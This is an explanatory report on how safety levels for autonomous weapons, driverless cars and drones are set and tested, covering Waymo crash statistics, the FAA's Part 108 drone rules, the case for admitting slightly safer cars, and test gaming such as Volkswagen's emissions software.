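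The courts have not settled it either. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two rulings. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, which concerns who controls the software rather than how reliably it would choose targets.

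### The 2026 UN talks

Countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), its draft as of that December, would have barred countries from acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

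The draft report of July 2026 kept a similar approach. It required testing in realistic and variable conditions and adequate predictability and reliability in the functions that identify, select and engage targets, according to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The word "adequately" would have left each government to set the level. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a rule from earlier drafts limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

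The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a United Nations meeting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who supports a treaty, described the report as heavily watered down. Not everyone read its wording on human judgement the same way. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

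The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November, had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Early in the week most countries backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to any reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

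## How much testing it takes to show that a threshold is met

A machine that completes a test without a single failure may still fail sometimes, and the length of the test limits how often. Suppose it has a probability *p* of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

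(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

For a car, each mile can count as a trial. California requires 50,000 test miles before driverless testing of a light vehicle. If nobody dies during those miles, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 per million miles. The US rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so this limit is roughly 5,000 times the human rate. Even a car that killed someone every 20,000 miles on average would have an 8% chance of completing the test without a death.

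In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rates of crashes, injuries and deaths.

| Human rate | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than this | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
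| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

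### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Over 11.3 billion miles, drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 124 deaths, and a system that was 20% safer would cause about 99. Counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, so these counts would vary by about 10. The difference of 25 deaths gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In a test one-tenth as long, the expected figures would be 12 and 10, and random variation could easily obscure the difference.

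Halving the safety improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed to demonstrate it. A system that was 5% safer would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it, about as far as all Americans drive in three and a half weeks. A law that required automated cars to be far safer than people could therefore be easier to enforce than one that required them to be slightly safer.

On an engineering mailing list in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough for mass operation to begin. A regulator can't use the record of a large fleet to decide whether to allow that fleet. Aviation authorities face the same problem.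 Most airliners have had few accidents, but the authorities must decide whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

The arithmetic also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the test conditions match later use. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Strigini defended the calculation as a best-case check, because a claim that fails even under these favourable assumptions is certainly too strong.

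### Failures too rare to find by testing

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

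Programmers usually fix each bug they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. A reliability growth model extrapolates from that trend to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied such a model to an experimental program whose probability of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a flight computer handling ten inputs a second. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs seldom cause a failure.

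Running the tests faster than real time can help if a system receives very few inputs. It helps much less with flight controls, which already use most of their computer's capacity. Testers must also check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

**Evidence from before the test.** Before a car goes on the road, people know more about it than its mileage. In 1993 Strigini and Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, approached the problem using Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability based on earlier evidence and updates it as test results arrive. If someone with no earlier information treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, *t* hours without a failure imply only a 50% chance of getting through the next *t* hours. Strigini recalled that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence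 that an aircraft met a limit of one accident in a billion flight hours.

Earlier evidence can help much more when the limit is less extreme, as it is for cars. Suppose design reviews and track tests make engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and they think that otherwise it equals the human rate. The car then drives 76 million miles without a death. A car with the lower rate would have a 92% chance of doing this, and a car with the human rate would have a 44% chance. The record is about twice as likely if the car is safer, so the odds that it is safer rise from 9:1 to 19:1, making the engineers 95% sure.

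If the engineers had started only 50% sure, they would have needed about 300 million miles. If they had been 90% sure but one person had died during the test, they would have needed about 310 million. The dispute therefore shifts from the mileage to whether the initial 90% was justified, and the developer has a strong incentive to overstate that figure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used a conservative form of Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses pessimistic assumptions for the rest. The method can greatly reduce the mileage required, but only when the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. A safety case is supposed to provide those reasons, so its quality affects how much the test miles can prove.

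### What Waymo's driverless miles show

Since Kalra and Paddock wrote, Waymo's fleet has driven almost as far as their minimum test distance for deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. By June 2026, the total on Waymo's safety website had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

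Waymo compares its crash record with the crashes that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published. The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
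| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its cars rarely cause these rear-end crashes but can't always avoid being hit.

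An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% lower. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

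### Disputes over the human benchmark

**Unreported crashes.** About half of all crashes involving human drivers, and a third of those that injure someone, are not reported to police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless-car companies, however, have had to report even trivial contacts to federal regulators. Waymo corrects for this difference by raising the injury-crash rate for human drivers, on the assumption that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are just as large.

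Teoh and colleagues instead removed the minor incidents from the companies' reports. They read all the companies' own descriptions of 736 crashes and kept 159, which required subjective judgement. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. The model classed 18% of the crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag, although the company had recorded its deployment elsewhere on the form. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every recorded airbag deployment.

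Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use one rate for each whole urban area. The choice matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the dense city centre probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is below both benchmarks, by 90% and 47% respectively.

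Neither study covers all conditions. None of the cities has much snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data do not record it. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.

A driverless car between trips has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes above a minimum severity, compared with 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its results show almost the same improvement for airbag deployments as for injuries. That is a good answer about the fleet's overall effect on injuries, but it doesn't show how safe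 a passenger is.

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. Exaggerated mileage alone could not plausibly explain its results, because Waymo would have to overstate the distance more than fivefold to make an average injury rate look like an 82% reduction. Missing crashes are a more realistic worry, given that Cruise filed a false report about its worst crash. But federal law requires Waymo to report injury crashes, and a serious one would be hard to hide. The larger problem is that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. A regulator that wants to enforce a limit on crashes per mile must first require them to report their mileage.

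Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they do not directly test the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says the crash rate of unimpaired, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has used data from the insurer Swiss Re to compare its claims record with that of people driving newer cars. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group, but the group also includes drunk drivers.

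### Whether there are enough miles to judge deaths

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to show that they have fewer injury crashes than average drivers in these cities. The evidence on deaths is not yet conclusive. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have averaged only about one over that distance.

The human benchmark is 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower at the 95% level if it had been involved in none or one, but not if it had been involved in two. Its published total of three crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether fewer than two were fatal. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically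 significant result on deaths. The benchmark may also be too high for this comparison, because people do a larger share of their driving than Waymo does on fast roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human rate, Waymo would probably need 300 to 600 million miles to show that its rate is lower, depending on the benchmark. At its average pace since January 2025, it would reach 600 million miles in about two years. If the true rate is only 20% lower, it would need more than 5 billion miles.

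An absolute limit can require even more driving. To show directly that it meets the EU's indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

### Ways to need fewer miles

A surrogate measure uses common events to stand in for rare ones. In the 2013 figures, injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and hard braking is more common still. For automatic landing, the variation in where aircraft ordinarily touch down is a surrogate measure.

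A surrogate must have a known relationship with the harm it represents, and that relationship may differ between people and machines. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up only 19–56% as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The human ratio of deaths to injuries includes crashes in which a drunk driver hits a tree at high speed, which a driverless car should almost never do. Waymo's serious crashes have also fallen by more than its injury crashes. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate deaths from driverless crashes by applying the human ratio to the number of injuries. Hard braking is also ambiguous as a surrogate, because a car may brake hard either to escape danger or because it has misjudged an empty road.

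**Staged scenarios.** Testers can also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 10,000 miles. A company that stages this 3,000 times without a collision can be 95% confident that the car would hit the child in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. At that rate, these encounters would cause less than one collision per 10 million miles. Encountering the situation 3,000 times on the road would take about 30 million miles of driving.

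To estimate the total crash rate, the company must multiply how often each situation occurs by how often the car fails in it, then add up the results. This requires knowing how common each situation is and staging tests that resemble real driving. The estimate leaves out the risk from any dangerous situation that nobody thought to stage.

Developers can test many more scenarios in a simulator than on a test track. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

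The 82% figure is the more impressive result, because a car that obeys the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol would avoid many of the mistakes that start fatal crashes. But all of these crashes began with human errors, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that software might cause. The results also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces what the sensors detect and how other people would react, which is harder to check for city traffic than for a landing aircraft.

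These methods can show that a system is unsafe much sooner than road mileage can. They can also justify the initial confidence that a Bayesian calculation depends on. Kalra and Paddock recommended combining them with pilot services and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, because no method would remove all uncertainty before launch.

### Each software version needs its own evidence

All of this evidence describes the software that was running at the time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any reliability claim specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment. The paper is mainly about chatbots, but it makes the same point about vehicles, whose software and surroundings change.

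Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. From February 2025 to June 2026, it averaged about 12.6 million miles a month. If one version drove that distance in a month, it would have eight or nine injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, clearly fewer than the human benchmark of about 48. But human drivers would have fewer than three crashes involving serious injury or death over the same distance, so even a month with no such crashes would not show a statistically significant difference.

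Pooling test miles across software versions is reasonable if updates generally make the cars safer, because the combined figure then understates how safe the latest version is. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo tests, tracking how often human drivers took over as the software changed. They thought the models could help companies plan their testing. But a trend of improvement does not guarantee that the next update will be safer. Engineers who retrain a neural network to recognise cyclists better may also make it respond worse to pedestrians, and millions of miles driven before the update would not reveal that fault.

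UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to keep track of such changes. Manufacturers assign an identification number to the software that affects each approved system, and inspectors can read the number from the vehicle to find out which approved software it is running. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority, which can require new tests. The regulation does not determine how many of the earlier test miles still count as evidence. The FDA's change control plans for medical software come closer to settling this, because they specify a test for each new version.

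A Waymo recall illustrates both problems. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children cross. The school district in Austin had recorded about 20 violations. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the Austin incidents did not affect that record because they injured no one. The remedy was a software update, and the earlier miles could not establish how the new version would behave around school buses.

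## Who sets the level, and how safe is safe enough

Testing can measure a machine's failure rate, but someone still has to decide what rate to allow. Lawmakers have given that decision to very different bodies.

| Who sets the level | What it knows best | Whose interests it answers to | How others can challenge the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What the public will tolerate | Voters, and the groups that lobby it | Elections, amendments and, in some countries, constitutional courts |
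| Government agency | Test data, incident reports and past accidents | The government of the day | Public consultation and lawsuits |
| International body | How rules have worked in many countries | Member governments | A government can object or decline to apply the rule |
| Industry standards committee | How the machines work and fail | Its members, many of whom work for firms that must meet the standard | Joining the committee, or persuading an agency to reject the standard |
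| Manufacturer | Its own product, including faults it has not published | Its owners and customers | Refusal by an authority, or lawsuits after an accident |

The organizations that know most about a machine usually gain most from a lenient level, which is why many laws don't let them set it alone. For example, EU law lets the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle propose its own acceptance criteria, but an authority can reject them. This works only if the authority understands the machine well enough to challenge the proposal. Outsiders also need to know what the authority decided, but they cannot examine the requirements that the FAA relaxed for Garmin's emergency landing system.

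A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk a society should accept. But it seldom sets a number, and the executive can set aside the ones it does, as President Biden did with the 1% limit on exported cluster munitions. International bodies are the hardest for ordinary citizens to influence, because only governments vote in them.

Agencies have mixed motives too. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls safety the agency's "North Star", but it also promises to unleash the benefits of drones and says American investment in them thrives on less bureaucracy. These aims often don't conflict, but they do when the agency chooses a required level of safety, because a stricter level costs the industry more.

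### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The FAA plans to rely heavily on industry committees for drones. Under its current rules, a pilot or observer must keep most commercial drones in view unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The rules would cover uses such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying, at or below 400 ft, with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 lb.

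These drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Approval would instead go through these steps:

1. A committee of experts agrees a technical standard. Much of this work falls to Committee F38 of ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Autonomy Global's *Developing ASTM Standards to Support FAA’s Future Part 108 Rules* lists manufacturers, operators, software developers and regulators among those who can take part.
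2. The FAA decides whether to accept the standard as a "means of compliance", a recognised way of showing that a product meets a rule.
3. The manufacturer designs and tests its drone to the standard and sets the drone's operating limits.
4. The manufacturer sends the FAA a declaration of compliance. It must also agree to hand over test, inspection or flight data on request, as Woolpert's *Part 108*, a guide from a surveying company, explains.
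5. The FAA grants an "airworthiness acceptance" for the drone.
6. The operator applies separately for permission to fly it.

The manufacturer's declaration resembles the self-certification of American cars, but here the agency must first approve the standard that the manufacturer declares it has met. The FAA already uses this method for small aeroplanes, and it doesn't always accept a committee's standards in full. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), it adopted one ASTM standard only "with changes". Later FAA guidance, which cites a notice of November 2026, rejects particular clauses of others.

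Manufacturers have reason to want a shared standard. Maxwell, writing for ASTM about an earlier rule on drone identification, explained that without one, each company would have to devise its own way of showing compliance and persuade the FAA to accept it. A small company might not manage that. The drawback is that drone company employees help write the standard their employers will use to show compliance, while people who live under the flight paths are unlikely to join a technical committee.

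The test is also incomplete. ASTM's *Revision of F3196-18 Standard Practice for Seeking Approval for Beyond Visual Line* is a project to guide companies in using the F38 standards under Part 108. The rule could therefore take effect before the committees finish deciding how well a drone must perform.

**Limits on exposure.** The FAA itself would set the limits on each operation, and DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) tabulates them. The limits depend partly on population density, which is divided into five categories, from nearly empty land to the centres of major cities. With a basic permit, a delivery company could fly up to 100 drones of 55 lb over areas in the three least crowded categories. A farming business could fly ten drones of up to 1,320 lb, but only over areas in the least crowded category. To exceed such limits, a company would usually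 need an operating certificate, for which the FAA would examine its operations, training and safety management more closely.

These limits reduce the harm that a falling drone can do without setting how often one may fall. In 2022 an advisory committee had asked the FAA to go further and set one acceptable level of risk for all types of drone operation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA BVLOS ARC report published*. Operators could then have chosen how to show that they met it. The committee included Amazon's delivery business and Wing, Alphabet's drone company, and its 70 recommendations formed the basis of Part 108, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2022) opposed some of them, arguing that they would make the airspace less safe.

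The pilots object mainly to how the proposal treats crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts. A silent one would sometimes have to give way to the drone, and its pilot may not see a small drone in time. The proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most crowded districts. AOPA (2025) and other groups asked the FAA to extend that requirement to all airspace. Some drone manufacturers replied that even the limited requirement was unrealistic, and that more crewed aircraft should carry broadcasting equipment.

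CSIS largely agrees with the pilots on this point. Population density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to the chance of a midair collision, because low-flying aircraft can be common over thinly populated land. A drone could meet every accepted standard and still be unable to detect a crop-spraying plane.

Pilots have had several chances to object. The FAA reopened its consultation on these provisions in January 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that interested groups could still put their case to the White House office that reviews major regulations. Standards can also lose their status after the FAA accepts them. An existing federal rule for small drones flown over people (eCFR) allows the FAA to withdraw its acceptance of a means of compliance if it finds that the method does not meet the requirements.

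The final version of Part 108 reached the White House on 10 July 2026, after an April deadline set by executive order. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The FAA had not published the final version by then, so its terms may differ from the proposal.

### The case for admitting slightly safer cars

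Whoever sets the level has to decide whether to admit a machine that is only a little safer than a person. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that regulators should. They compared admitting automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. They assumed that the cars would keep improving after their introduction.

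A much simpler model shows where such savings come from. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year. Automated cars do 2% of all driving in their first year, and their share grows by two percentage points each year. They start 10% safer than people and gain eight percentage points a year, so they are 90% safer by year 11.

- In the first year they save 40,000 × 2% × 10% = 80 lives.
- Over the first ten years they save about 25,500.
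- If the law makes them wait until year 11, they save nobody in that decade. Afterwards they lag behind by 20% of all driving, which costs 7,200 lives a year until the early adopters' growth levels off.

If the cars never became more than 10% safer, they would save only 4,400 lives in the first decade. Most of the benefit therefore depends on later improvement and early adoption rather than on the 10% margin. A regulator who relies on this argument should ask for evidence that the cars are improving, and should be ready to withdraw permission if the improvement stops.

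The 10% level is also nearly impossible to enforce. By the method in Kalra's earlier study, a fleet would have to drive roughly 50 billion miles to demonstrate a 10% reduction in deaths. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) make this one of their main objections to judging automated cars by total deaths.

If early crashes destroy public trust, a long enough backlash could make early deployment save fewer lives than waiting. In this example, a fleet that was 10% safer and did a tenth of the driving would still kill about 3,600 people a year, or ten a day. If the public reacted by having the cars banned from the end of year 3 until year 16, the early start would have saved about 1,000 lives. Under the stricter policy, the cars would have entered service in year 11 and saved 10,800 lives by the end of year 15.

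Nobody knows how likely that is. The 2023 crash in San Francisco ended Cruise's robotaxi service, but Waymo kept operating and has expanded to several more cities. That suggests people can distinguish between companies. But it is weak evidence of how people would react to a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, because Waymo's record is much better than that.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, also object to exposing today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones. This is a strong objection to allowing cars on the road that are more dangerous than human drivers, in the hope that they will improve. It is weaker against a car that is already 10% safer on average, unless that car is more dangerous for some people.

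### What an average can hide

Comparing an automated car with the average driver can be misleading, even apart from who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A mediocre automated car that kept to the safest roads could therefore look several times safer than the average driver.

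Newer equipment can have a similar effect. Suppose a company fits automatic emergency braking to all its cars, and this prevents more deaths than its driving software adds. The cars would compare well with older vehicles, even though they would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" and cite an analysis by Noah Goodall of a driver-supervised system, in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the automation on than with it off. The fair comparison is with the same car driven by a person.

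They want a vehicle to satisfy six criteria together:

- It is at least as safe overall as a human driver in comparable conditions, a test known as "positive risk balance" that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017.
- It does not transfer risk to vulnerable people.
- It does not drive negligently, meaning with less care than a person of ordinary prudence would take.
- It conforms to the industry's safety standards, which give some reason to expect good results before there is enough mileage to measure them.
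- It meets regulators' requirements for specific risks, not just for the total.
- It addresses other ethical concerns, including fairness.

An automated fleet could reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some road users. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the occupants chose to travel in the car and benefit from the journey, while the pedestrians did neither. A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if the total falls.

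If regulators applied that rule rigidly, they would keep Goodall's car off the road, saving 100 pedestrians but letting 1,000 occupants die. But regulators usually have better options than accepting or rejecting the whole fleet. They could restrict the car to motorways, where there are few pedestrians, or cap its speed in towns until the company fixes the fault.

A fairness requirement also needs enough data about each group. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians is good evidence that its overall improvement has not come from putting them at greater risk. Smaller groups are much harder to assess. Human drivers would have had roughly 1,000 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. If 1% of those involved wheelchair users, that would be about ten crashes. A fleet that halved the danger to wheelchair users would then have less than a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant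 improvement, while a fleet that doubled it would have about an 80% chance of being detected. A regulator could therefore use a fairness requirement to restrict a fleet that is harming a group, but could not sensibly demand proof of safety for every small group before launch.

**Blameworthy failures.** In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, a fleet cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. People would ask why the company had not made its cars stop. The Law Commissions had raised much the same objection to an average standard. Judging fleets by such failures is also practical, because an investigator can establish that a car ignored a stop sign without waiting for billions of miles of data. Waymo's recall over school buses was likewise based on violations that had injured no one.

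A good past average is also weak evidence about the risk of an event that makes every car fail at once. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a bad software update and a power cut that disables traffic lights across a city.

Each added criterion gives a regulator another reason to delay a vehicle that might save lives. The negligence requirement seems worth the possible delay because companies can usually fix faults caused by negligence. Fairness is harder to apply, and a regulator would need to decide in advance how much extra harm to a group is too much. Without such limits, the six criteria could become as vague as the word "safe".

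### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people expect more from machines than from drivers. In a survey published in 2018, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. They compared the levels of risk that equal shares of people accepted and found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about one-hundredth of the existing traffic risk.

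Waymo's published record is in the lower range. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver for injury crashes and about 19 times as safe for crashes involving serious injury or death. The independent study for IIHS implies that they are only about three times as safe for police-reportable crashes.

To prove a hundredfold reduction in deaths, a fleet in Waymo's cities would need to drive nearly 14 billion miles without a fatal crash, which would take 90 years at Waymo's recent pace. A legislature that required this proof before allowing the cars on the road would in effect ban them.

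The British government used discussion instead of a numerical survey. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops, two each in the city of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants questioned an expert, sorted cards describing road incidents, discussed what evidence would convince them that a vehicle was safe, and completed surveys before and after the workshops.

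Participants thought government should set the standard. They said they distrusted safety information that came directly from manufacturers, and they put most trust in independent certification and results from real roads. These preferences fit British authorisation better than American self-certification.

Participants' views on the level were less settled. Most accepted the careful and competent driver as a benchmark once they understood that it meant someone better than average. Many drivers believed that most people already drive that well, while many non-drivers said they felt unsafe on the road. When participants judged particular incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. The public may therefore expect a vehicle authorised under this standard never to crash.

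Six workshops cannot represent the whole country, and the researchers recommended a nationally representative survey. Even a large survey might be a poor guide to what people will do. The workshop participants knew little about real collision rates, and someone who doesn't know how dangerous driving is can hardly mean anything precise by "a hundred times safer". People can also ask for more safety in a survey without paying more or waiting longer for it, but may then take whichever taxi is cheaper or arrives sooner. In a small example of this gap, workshop participants wanted companies to publish as much data as possible but suggested that they might not look at all of it.

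People may also demand more safety in practice than they say they do in surveys. Someone who accepts a fivefold safety improvement in a survey may refuse to ride in a robotaxi the week after one kills a child.

Regulators could watch what people do instead of asking them, but passenger numbers show only what passengers will accept. A cyclist who shares the street with a robotaxi has not chosen to use it and cannot opt out, so someone still has to ask the cyclist. Asking which failures would be unforgivable, or whose evidence to trust, is likely to get more dependable answers than asking for a numerical safety level.

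## How tests are gamed and what prevents it

Once a law sets the level of performance a machine must reach, a company can win permission by building a machine that performs well or by making a poor one look good. Gaming means meeting the test or the reporting rule without having the performance it is meant to show, and it does not require fraud. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a laboratory result decides whether a car can go on sale, engineers will work to improve that result, and the car's behaviour on the road may not improve with it.

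### Volkswagen's diesel software

In the standard US emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds and hardly moving the steering wheel. Volkswagen programmed about half a million American diesel cars to recognise these conditions. According to the notice of violation the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

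Volkswagen sold cars that ran their emissions controls in full when sensor readings matched the certification test. The company admitted that it intended this calibration to run only during certification, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In ordinary driving, the controls did less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

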